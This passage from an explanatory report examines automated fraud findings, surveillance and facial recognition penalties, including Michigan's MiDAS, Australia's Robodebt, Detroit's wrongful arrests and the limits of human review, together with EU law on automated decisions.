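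Beraja and colleagues found that purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest in China. Governments buy more of it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could mislead. The researchers instead compared how protest in different places responded to fine weather, which brings people out to protest. Fine weather increased protest less where the police had already bought more facial recognition. This makes it more likely that the technology, or something that came with it, kept people at home.

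Xu assumes that surveillance makes repression more selective. Xinjiang seems to contradict this, since surveillance there led to people being detained for phone calls and beards. Both can be true, because better information narrows repression only if the ruler wants it narrowed. Golden Shield helped police track activists, many of whom they presumably knew already. In Xinjiang, the government suspected much of the population and used data to decide whom to detain first.

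Neither study measures how many people the police punished by mistake, so neither shows that accuracy made surveillance effective. Moscow's preventive detentions could reduce protest even if most of the people detained had not planned to protest, because news of the detentions could deter their friends. Autocrats face a calibration dilemma, but the two studies suggest that surveillance can be effective despite it.

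### Whether the type of government explains the harm

Sania and colleagues expected the dangerous features of the six systems they studied to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found similar ones in both. Authorities in Moscow repurposed fare gates to find protesters, and American police search a network of plate readers partly funded by private neighbourhoods. Russia's biometric law exempts the security services, while Britain has relied on a patchwork of guidance to govern its facial recognition vans.

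The researchers chose systems that already looked worrying and had enough information available in English. They searched for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. They did not measure how many people each system harmed. The study can therefore show that democracies build dangerous systems, but not that democracy makes no difference.

These cases suggest that outside scrutiny makes a difference after a system is developed. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, its welfare fraud software, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and abandoned it. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally shut down. Amsterdam and the British police let outsiders evaluate their software, whereas the Xinjiang authorities have not published even pilot results. In the American visa cases, the government punished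 people for speech much as Russia's did, but some of them won in court.

This pattern has exceptions among both authoritarian states and democracies. In China, Zhengzhou punished the officials who misused health codes. Israel holds competitive elections, yet people in Gaza had no way to contest being on Lavender's list. In the democratic cases, the harm often fell on people who could not vote there, including foreign students, welfare applicants without citizenship and Palestinians in Gaza. A person's protection may depend less on a country's form of government than on whether that person can hold the government accountable for a mistake.

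## Inquiries into penalties issued without human review

Courts, auditors and the agencies themselves have reviewed penalties issued by several welfare systems to count the mistakes. In Michigan, officials rechecked more than 60,000 fraud findings, so the share of wrong penalties there is known. Such figures are rare in political cases, and no court has done a similar count for Xinjiang's detention lists or Moscow's metro arrests.

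The people penalised were benefit claimants and drivers, not dissidents. A payslip or a clear photograph can often settle whether they broke a rule, but no such document can settle whether someone is disloyal. Several of these systems used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but much of Xinjiang's platform does too.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefit. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", rules that the unemployment agency had written.

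The process began when the wages an employer reported did not match a claimant's record. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the state, although it had no way of assessing intent. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even for people who said they had made a mistake.

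MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then had the tax authorities intercept any tax refund. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Many people had no reason to watch for a questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. A staff member opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had been deleting the agency's emails because she no longer wanted benefits. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. It later reconsidered her case.

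The agency's consultants, CSG, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed and that the questionnaire be clearly marked as mandatory. The agency did neither. But CSG had also urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and that reluctance may have been one of the few protections claimants had.

### The findings nobody appealed

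Michigan stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and later rechecked the findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

| Original decision | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
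| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

People often quote a higher figure, 93%, as the system's error rate. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) shows that this figure comes from an early review of 22,427 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the number of fraud cases MiDAS had flagged at 53,633, so the early review covered about 42% of them.

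Some claimants still owed money after their cases were reversed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The software had often correctly detected a problem with the payment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which was the basis for the penalty.

Claimants had resolved only 4,955 other cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency in 8% of the fraud appeals the state's auditor examined. Most of the people who didn't appeal had also been wrongly accused, so an agency that took the absence of an appeal as a sign of guilt would have been wrong about 70% of the time.

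Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often. This is some evidence that human involvement helped, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. They also applied the same logic trees as the software. Partway through the review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in this group involved the agency's practice of spreading a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, which made it look as if people had been working in weeks when they were unemployed.

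Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million, but *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes further harm, including bankruptcies, lost homes and credit checks that people still fail. About 3,000 people shared a further $20 million settlement, which a court finally approved in January 2024. Many others could not join because the case covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

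### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) describes the Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Under the scheme, anyone who could not explain the difference owed a debt.

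The example below uses invented figures but resembles the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year and then received a student benefit. Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims a benefit from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
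| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit received | None | Full rate |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | $175 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt comes to $2,275. The system could automatically add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to about $2,500. The student reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only if income is steady, and benefit recipients' income rarely is. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the official inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that from under 3% to 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, depending on the benefit. Averaging can also hide an overpayment, for example if someone earned most of the year's income while claiming.

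The system was attractive because it needed few staff. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, explains that officials had previously investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. The new system was to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many. The main savings came from no longer using official powers to ask employers for wage records. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

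Glenn criticised the letters, the helpline and the automatic fee, but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had when it made each decision. By that standard, the student's $2,500 debt is accurate too. Glenn also rejected the term "error rate" for the roughly 20% of cases in which contact with the recipient showed that there was no debt. He had a point, because that figure leaves out wrong debts that people never managed to challenge, but this omission makes the true error rate harder to know and does not lower it.

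The government eventually admitted that averaging alone was not a legal basis for a debt. Beach found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals don't show how many people owed nothing, since some may really have been overpaid and the government could have proved it properly. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

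A tribunal repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging in individual appeals, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that officials track important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Without publication, people who appeal have to work out for themselves arguments that have already succeeded.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, so the average payment is at most A$3,800.

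### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which parents' applications for childcare allowance to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official then examined the applications with the highest risk scores, but was not told why the model had chosen them.

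People made many of the decisions that did the most harm. If parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves or could not produce a document, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. For years, the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule, so parents could lose an appeal even if they proved that their mistake was trivial. The court changed its position in 2019.

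Some families lost the allowance before the authority had established that they had done anything wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who used a childminding agency that officials suspected of fraud. The authority had stopped their payments in 2014, and many waited a long time for an answer to their objections.

A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified for redress. Because parents apply for redress themselves, this number does not measure the share of the authority's decisions that were wrong. It is also unclear how many of these parents the risk model selected, since officials opened investigations for other reasons too.

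### Flights that nobody took

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began using Home Office travel records to find families who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, notes that HMRC at first suspended payments immediately, without warning the families.

The travel records were a poor guide to where people lived. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* explains that they could show a family's flight out of the country but not the flight home. They also included unused bookings. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports one such case, in which a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Payroll records could have shown that many parents were still working in Britain, but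 HMRC had dropped an early check of those records and restored it only after the problems emerged.

HMRC's account of the errors changed over time. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that in November HMRC said it had restored more than 3,600 payments. By January it had restored about 17,000. It had found that 1,109 families, just under 5%, were breaking the rules. Another 5,600 had not responded, so HMRC treated them as having left the country.

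In March, according to The Detail, HMRC counted about 13,700 wrongful suspensions and 9,600 ineligible families out of 23,800, so by HMRC's count 40% of the suspensions were correct. The 9,600 presumably include many families who never replied. Some had probably emigrated and had no reason to answer, but others may have moved house within Britain, so the true share could be well below 40%.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. This figure may be lower than HMRC's own because the two bodies counted different things.

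The scheme still looked like a financial success. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) puts estimated savings at £60 million from the first 23,794 enquiries, compared with the £128 million HMRC had initially assumed for the year. HMRC estimated a return of 14 to 1, while the government usually expects at least 3 to 1. But the family, not HMRC, bears the loss from a missed rent payment, so an agency that considers only its own budget will set C_FP, the cost of a false positive in the threshold formula, far too low.

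HMRC has since stopped suspending claims at the start of an enquiry based only on travel data and a payroll check. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that families now get at least a month to provide evidence, and another month before HMRC considers ending the payments.

### Treating silence as guilt

Michigan, Australia and Britain penalised people who did not respond to a letter. Whether silence is evidence of guilt depends on how often innocent people are silent. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people because their records don't match, and 200 of them have broken a rule. If a quarter of each group fails to reply, 200 of the 250 silent people are innocent. This is 80%, the same share as among everyone who got a letter, so the agency learns nothing about guilt from the silence. If rule-breakers are twice as likely not to reply, for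 example 40% compared with 20%, two thirds of the silent people are still innocent.

Political systems have similar rules, such as the "no explanation" option in Xinjiang's police app and Russia's treatment of unread draft notices. A frightened person may be less likely than a benefit claimant to answer an official's questions, so their silence may be even weaker evidence.

The agencies also reversed the burden of proof by making claimants disprove overpayments. A missing payslip then leads to a penalty, although it would prevent one if officials had to prove the overpayment. Some facts are particularly hard for the accused to prove, such as not having boarded a plane. The reversal also lets an agency send out thousands of letters without first deciding which of its suspicions deserve an investigation.

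When the state imposes a penalty before an appeal, the burden of delay shifts to the person accused. Michigan's backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17. The state has a reason to clear such a backlog if it can't collect until a judge decides, but if it already has the money, the claimant needs the quick decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency generally stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it.

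Harsh penalties can, however, expose errors sooner. British families noticed at once when their payments stopped, and the National Audit Office says HMRC took steps to improve the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for almost two years, and Robodebt lasted more than four. Journalists and members of parliament may have contributed as much to HMRC's faster response as the suddenness of the penalty did. A protester whose travel permit disappears will also notice at once, but may have nobody safe to complain to.

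### Amsterdam stops before the launch

Amsterdam tried to find errors in its software before it affected many people. Smart Check (SlimmeCheck in Dutch) scored welfare applications to help officials decide which to investigate. A high score led to an investigation, not an automatic refusal.

Sania and colleagues note that the city developed the system itself. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describes the tests in detail. The first version was biased against people without Dutch citizenship even though the developers had left out nationality and gender. Other facts about a person can reveal much of the same information, so leaving out a sensitive category does not guarantee equal error rates.

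The developers adjusted the training data and reduced the difference. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, and the system was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The pilot showed, at fairly low expense, that correcting a bias in old records may not correct it for new applicants. Amsterdam could stop because it had decided in advance to measure wrongful flags and its caseworkers could still do the job without the software. An agency that has already dismissed its investigators will find it harder to switch a system off.

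### Scratching, phoning and a face on a bus

Traffic camera systems have mistaken scratching for phone use. In 2019 a driver in the Chinese city of Jining received a fine for using a phone after a camera photographed him scratching his face. The police cancelled it when he complained. In the Netherlands, a camera photographed Tim Hansen scratching his head with an empty hand in November 2023, and he received a €380 fine.

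Dutch police have a person check the images that the software flags, so Hansen's fine was not fully automated. The reviewer evidently made the same mistake as the software. A hand beside an ear looks like a phone call at a glance, especially to someone who has just been told the picture may show one. Reviewers therefore have to look for the phone itself and reject the flag if they can't see it.

In 2018, cameras in Ningbo photographed people who crossed against a red light and, as a penalty, displayed their faces on a public screen. The screen showed Dong Mingzhu, the head of the air-conditioner manufacturer Gree, after a camera photographed her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. The software had recognised her correctly but had not established that a person was there. Anyone who looked at the picture could have seen the mistake, but the system published it before anyone did. The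 police deleted the image and said they would improve the software, but she had already been publicly shamed.

The Australian state of Queensland has people examine flagged photographs before it fines drivers for using phones or not wearing seatbelts. A 2025 Queensland Audit Office report on the ethical risks of artificial intelligence counted about 208 million automated assessments and about 114,000 fines in 2024, or one fine for every 1,800 assessments. With so many assessments, even a fairly accurate camera needs a check. If the software wrongly flagged one assessment in 1,000 and the state fined people without human review, it would issue about 208,000 wrong fines a year, more than all the fines it actually issued. The totals do not include how many flags the reviewers rejected or how many mistakes they missed, so they cannot prove that the review works well.

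Having a person check the photograph does not protect drivers from later mistakes. In 2023 Queensland admitted that it had wrongly given nearly 2,000 drivers double penalty points for seatbelt offences, and that hundreds of them had lost their licences as a result. The state had misapplied the points for repeat offences, which the people examining the photographs had no reason to check.

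## Safeguards and how well they work

Most safeguards have gaps like the one in Queensland, because each stops certain errors at one stage and misses the rest. Many also depend on the agency wanting to avoid punishing the wrong person, and a government looking for dissidents may not care much about that.

### Independent evidence before an arrest

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and daughters, for allegedly stealing watches from a shop. Their evidence was a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. The witness who picked out his photograph had seen the thief only on security video, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The city later agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). It also accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce until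 June 2028.

Since 2019, Detroit had barred police from arresting someone on the basis of a face match alone. That rule did not protect Porcha Woodruff from arrest in 2023, because the police also had a line-up. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this combination "a rigged lineup", because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit.

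An example with invented numbers shows how little such a line-up adds. Suppose a face search finds the right person half the time. If witnesses pick out the real culprit 70% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to only 58%. If the police instead use phone records that place 90% of culprits but only 2% of innocent lookalikes near the scene, a suspect whose phone was there is 98% likely to be guilty.

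The new rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), require detectives to have independent evidence of this sort before they hold a line-up. A match plus a line-up is never enough for a warrant. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Only eyewitnesses may view a line-up, they see one photograph at a time, and the police may not include the picture that the software found.

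Examiners also have to report how many other photographs of the same person were in the database, and when each was taken. If the software searched five pictures of a man and returned only one, its failure to return the other four is some evidence that he is not the culprit. In Woodruff's case, the form would have drawn attention to the age of her photograph, about eight years. Prosecutors receive the form whenever they charge someone after a face search, so the defence may see it too.

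Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024. BridgeDetroit reports that the 2025 total was 91% lower than in 2023, and that the department attributes the fall to the new rules. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead.

The 91% figure measures how often police used the software, not how often they made mistakes. It implies about 100 searches in 2023. If police ran that many every year from 2017, about 700 searches led to the three known wrongful arrests. At that rate, nine searches a year would lead to one wrongful arrest about every 26 years. Making searches rare does protect people, but a few years without a wrongful arrest won't show whether the rules have made each search safer.

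The settlement also required an audit of earlier arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Detroit's rules do not bind other police forces in Michigan, which can still ask the state police to run searches for them.

Independent evidence protects people whom the software has misidentified. It would not have helped Nikolay Glukhin, because more evidence would only have confirmed that he was the man with the cardboard figure. Detroit's rules also protect people who are correctly identified, by forbidding searches based "solely" on someone's political views or attendance at a lawful event. The word "solely" could still allow searches based partly on those grounds, but the rules leave much less room for them by restricting searches to violent crimes and home invasions.

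### How much human review can remove

In the country of 10 million, the software flagged 100,980 people, of whom 990 were organisers. The table shows what happens to those flags under different kinds of review. In it, a good reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones.

| Review | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,990 | 990 | 1% |
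| One good reviewer per case | 9,999 | 941 | 9% |
| Two good reviewers, with independent errors | 1,000 | 893 | 47% |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | 9,999 | 941 | 9% |

After one good review, the state would still punish more than ten innocent people for every organiser. For half the flags left after review to be correct, a single reviewer would have to reject about 99% of the wrong ones.

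At thirty minutes a case, the first review would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for some 30 people, compared with 561 hours at the 20 seconds a case reported for Lavender. A second review would take much less time because only 10,940 cases remain, but it is worth doing only if the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Whether reviewers correct the software or copy it

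The 90% in the table is an assumption. In experiments, people who know the software's answer tend to move towards it.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers whether difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. They analysed answers from 343 people. Without labels, the volunteers wrongly matched 19% of the pairs that showed different people. They wrongly matched 25% when these pairs were labelled "same person" and 17% when they were labelled "different people". The labels had the same effect whether the volunteers thought they came from a computer or from a human.

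The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, without making them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. A "same person" label lowered the requirement, which matters because someone who reviews flags sees only cases that the software has already called a match. If the reviewers in the country of 10 million did as well as the volunteers with a "same person" label, about 25,000 wrong flags and 713 correct ones would remain, a precision of about 3%. This only illustrates how sensitive the result is to the quality of review, because judging political files differs from judging faces and the researchers deliberately chose hard pairs.

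Earlier experiments by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also found that people matched faces less accurately when the label on the screen was wrong. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that reviewers relied more on the software when masks covered part of the face, yet remained just as confident. A police reviewer working from a blurred still may likewise rely more on the software without noticing.

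Other information in the file can matter more than the software's score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three possible matches, all presumably innocent. In one task, each possible match came with a random confidence score. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit.

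In the other task, the researchers picked one man at random and described him as having committed similar crimes. Among participants who chose anyone, 51% chose him, 26% chose a man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose a former serviceman. The faces were Black in this task and white in the scoring task, so the comparison between the two is uncertain. Still, a note that someone once attended a protest could plausibly affect a reviewer the same way a criminal record does.

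Professionals in other fields also follow bad AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The staff followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes interviews from the same project, in which professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Security officials may well put their agency's interests first too.

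Yet people do not always defer to software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that they frequently override algorithmic recommendations. In one trial, judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations about 70% of the time. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, but in another study the defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic advice. An override can therefore correct an error or introduce one, and the number of overrides is not enough to tell which.

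### Ben Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that almost none of these policies rest on evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Training reduces excessive trust in software but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. He notes that in earlier trials of live facial recognition in London, police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

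Green also objects that oversight rules make bad software acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm as better than people, then answer criticism by pointing to the people who check it. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use unreliable software, while the detective had little say in that decision.

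Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and to show by experiment that its proposed form of human review works. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm is acceptable only because people will often override it, he thinks the agency should improve it or drop it.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewers of these predictions have to outperform software that may be better at the task than they are, often using much the same information. When the task was to check a fact, EU officials rejected more than 80% of passenger matches and London police identified ten false alerts in a year, largely because they had information the software lacked, such as a date of birth or an identity card. Green's argument is strong for scores that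 estimate loyalty, because no document can show whether a score is right, but much weaker for face matches in the street.

### Making review harder to fake

Several proposed safeguards are meant to keep the software's answer from influencing the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the software's scores, showing the possible matches in random order, and having a colleague check each result without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers need the score, they could record their own judgment before seeing it, so that any later change is visible. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's answer improved the results.

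An agency can also test its reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime, to lists of possible matches. A security agency could do the same with files. If it added 500 innocent people's files to the pile and reviewers upheld the flags on 125, it would know that they were rejecting 75% of wrong flags rather than the 90% in the table. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require tests of this kind. It reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to ignore poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

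Reviewers also need to be able to override the system without harming their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that targets for the number of cases they process don't penalise overrides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that excessive trust in automation varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people are accountable for their decisions. But a reviewer in Xinjiang with an arrest quota would be accountable for detaining too few people, so accountability could discourage overrides there.

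### Notice, reasons and a hearing before the penalty

People can contest a flag only if they know about it. BridgeDetroit reports that New Jersey requires the authorities to tell defendants when investigators used facial recognition. Russia has no such rule, so Glukhin had to persuade a court that the police had used facial recognition.

A right to human review after the penalty offers limited protection because, as Green points out, the person has to know about the right, have the means to use it, and bear the harm while waiting. In Michigan, claimants resolved only about 7% of fraud findings through appeals. If 7% of the 9,999 innocent people left after one good review appealed and won, about 700 would have their penalties overturned and about 9,300 would not.

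Delaying the penalty until the appeal deadline has passed helps people who appeal, but not those who never open the letter notifying them of it. They need a rule requiring the state to prove its case to someone independent even if they don't respond.

Agencies object that a suspect who is warned may flee or destroy evidence. This is a real problem for arrests, and a common answer is to have a judge examine the evidence without telling the suspect. The risk seldom justifies fining someone, stopping a benefit or closing an account without warning, since the agency can usually wait a few weeks.

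Agencies also worry that giving reasons will teach people to evade the software. But the teacher needs to know only that her post about the wall triggered the flag, not the full list of banned phrases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in the air passenger case, C-817/19. Authorities may withhold their exact criteria at first, but passengers must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to go to court.

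### Audits that count the errors

Regular audits can find mistakes that nobody appeals, and a small sample can be enough. A random sample of 400 of the 100,980 flags would contain about four correct ones. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that almost certainly fewer than 3% of the flags are correct. Investigators would have to spend considerable time on each case, using evidence that the software did not have. To estimate how many organisers the system missed, they would also need to examine some people it did not flag.

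Audits of how officers use a system depend on honest records. Sania and colleagues report that police must enter a reason when they search Flock Safety's network of plate readers, but often write one too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. The company also cannot detect abuse by its users. Detroit's form makes vague answers harder to give because it asks for an incident number and the type of crime, which an auditor can check against the case file.

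Publishing the results matters as much as collecting them. Detroit's completed audit does little for someone arrested in 2018 if neither that person nor their lawyer learns what it found. The settlement partly addresses this by requiring the police to tell prosecutors about any past arrest or warrant based only on a face match, or on a face match and a line-up. Prosecutors may then pass the information to the defence.

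### Limits on who is screened and who shares the data

The most effective way to reduce wrong flags may be to screen fewer people. Suppose the police in the country of 10 million screened only 10,000 people whom other evidence connects with the banned movement, 100 of whom are organisers. The same software would flag 99 organisers and 99 others. Precision would rise from 1% to 50%, and the number of innocent people flagged would fall from about 100,000 to 99.

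However, the police would miss the other 900 organisers, who are outside the group. A government looking for terrorists may find that unacceptable. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a similar drawback when it required a specific danger before the police could run a dragnet search.

Limiting the size of a watchlist reduces the number of false matches. Rules also need to cover who may add a name, what evidence that person needs, and when the name comes off. Without such rules, even a very accurate camera can flag journalists every time they take the metro, as in Moscow.

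Data sharing can undo these limits. Sania and colleagues report that federal agencies have got around state restrictions on licence plate data through informal arrangements with local police or private owners. Detroit requires a formal agreement before another agency can ask it for a facial recognition search, and the request must meet Detroit's own rules. It also bans its officers from using the software to check immigration status. But the other agency can still go to the state police instead, so a local limit works best when the larger database has one too.

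### What European law requires

European law contains several of these safeguards, but they differ in scope, and one of the most specific does not apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | No significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions | Does not cover criminal policing |
| Police data directive, Article 11 | May 2018 | A similar limit on police decisions | National law can allow exceptions |
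| Court of Justice, C-817/19 | June 2022 | Individual human review of air passenger matches | Concerns only passenger data |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including social scoring | Does not cover systems used only for national security |
| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 | Human oversight, and two people to confirm a biometric identification | Police can be exempt from the two-person check |

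Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green warns that an agency could escape it by having an official approve every result without checking it. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Britain's Information Commissioner, for example, says that a decision does not fall outside the rule merely because a person has rubber-stamped it. But the regulators give no test for when review becomes meaningful.

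Article 11 of the police data directive is more relevant to dissent. If national law authorises automated decisions, it must at least give people the right to have a human intervene. The article also forbids profiling that discriminates against people based on sensitive data, including political opinions.

The Court of Justice went further for air passengers, requiring clear criteria for the officials who review matches so that they treat similar cases alike. It also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human control, partly because reviewers might not be able to find out why it had flagged someone. The passenger statistics suggest that the duty to review matches has a real effect.

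The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as *EU AI Omnibus* notes. They prohibit software that infers people's political opinions from their faces or other biometric data. They also restrict live facial recognition by police in public places to listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Moscow's use of metro cameras to stop likely protesters would be hard to fit into that list. But a government could argue that its system serves only national security, which the Act leaves to member states.

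The two-person check would address the copying problem. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page forbids acting on a biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In the table of reviews, a second independent check raised precision from 9% to 47%.

The check has two weaknesses. The explanatory notes reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allow one of the two people checking a match to be the system's operator, who has already seen the result. Police, migration and border authorities also need not follow the rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although they are the most likely to detain someone after a match.

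People whom police misidentify also cannot rely on the check yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of a delay on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms the new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement.

### What developers can refuse

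Companies that make AI models can forbid their use for repression and close the accounts of people who break the rule. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users had written sales pitches for a tool that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify those claims.

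The ban took away an assistant that helped write and repair the code. It probably did not stop the tool, because OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. The code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Anyone can download that model and run it on their own computer, so Meta has no account to close.

That choice of model is also worrying for anyone the tool might monitor, because Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged more benign items than any other model in Hu's main test. The test did not involve protest posts, so it does not measure the tool's error rate. Still, the case shows that someone can build a surveillance product on a model with serious weaknesses and promote it to the police.

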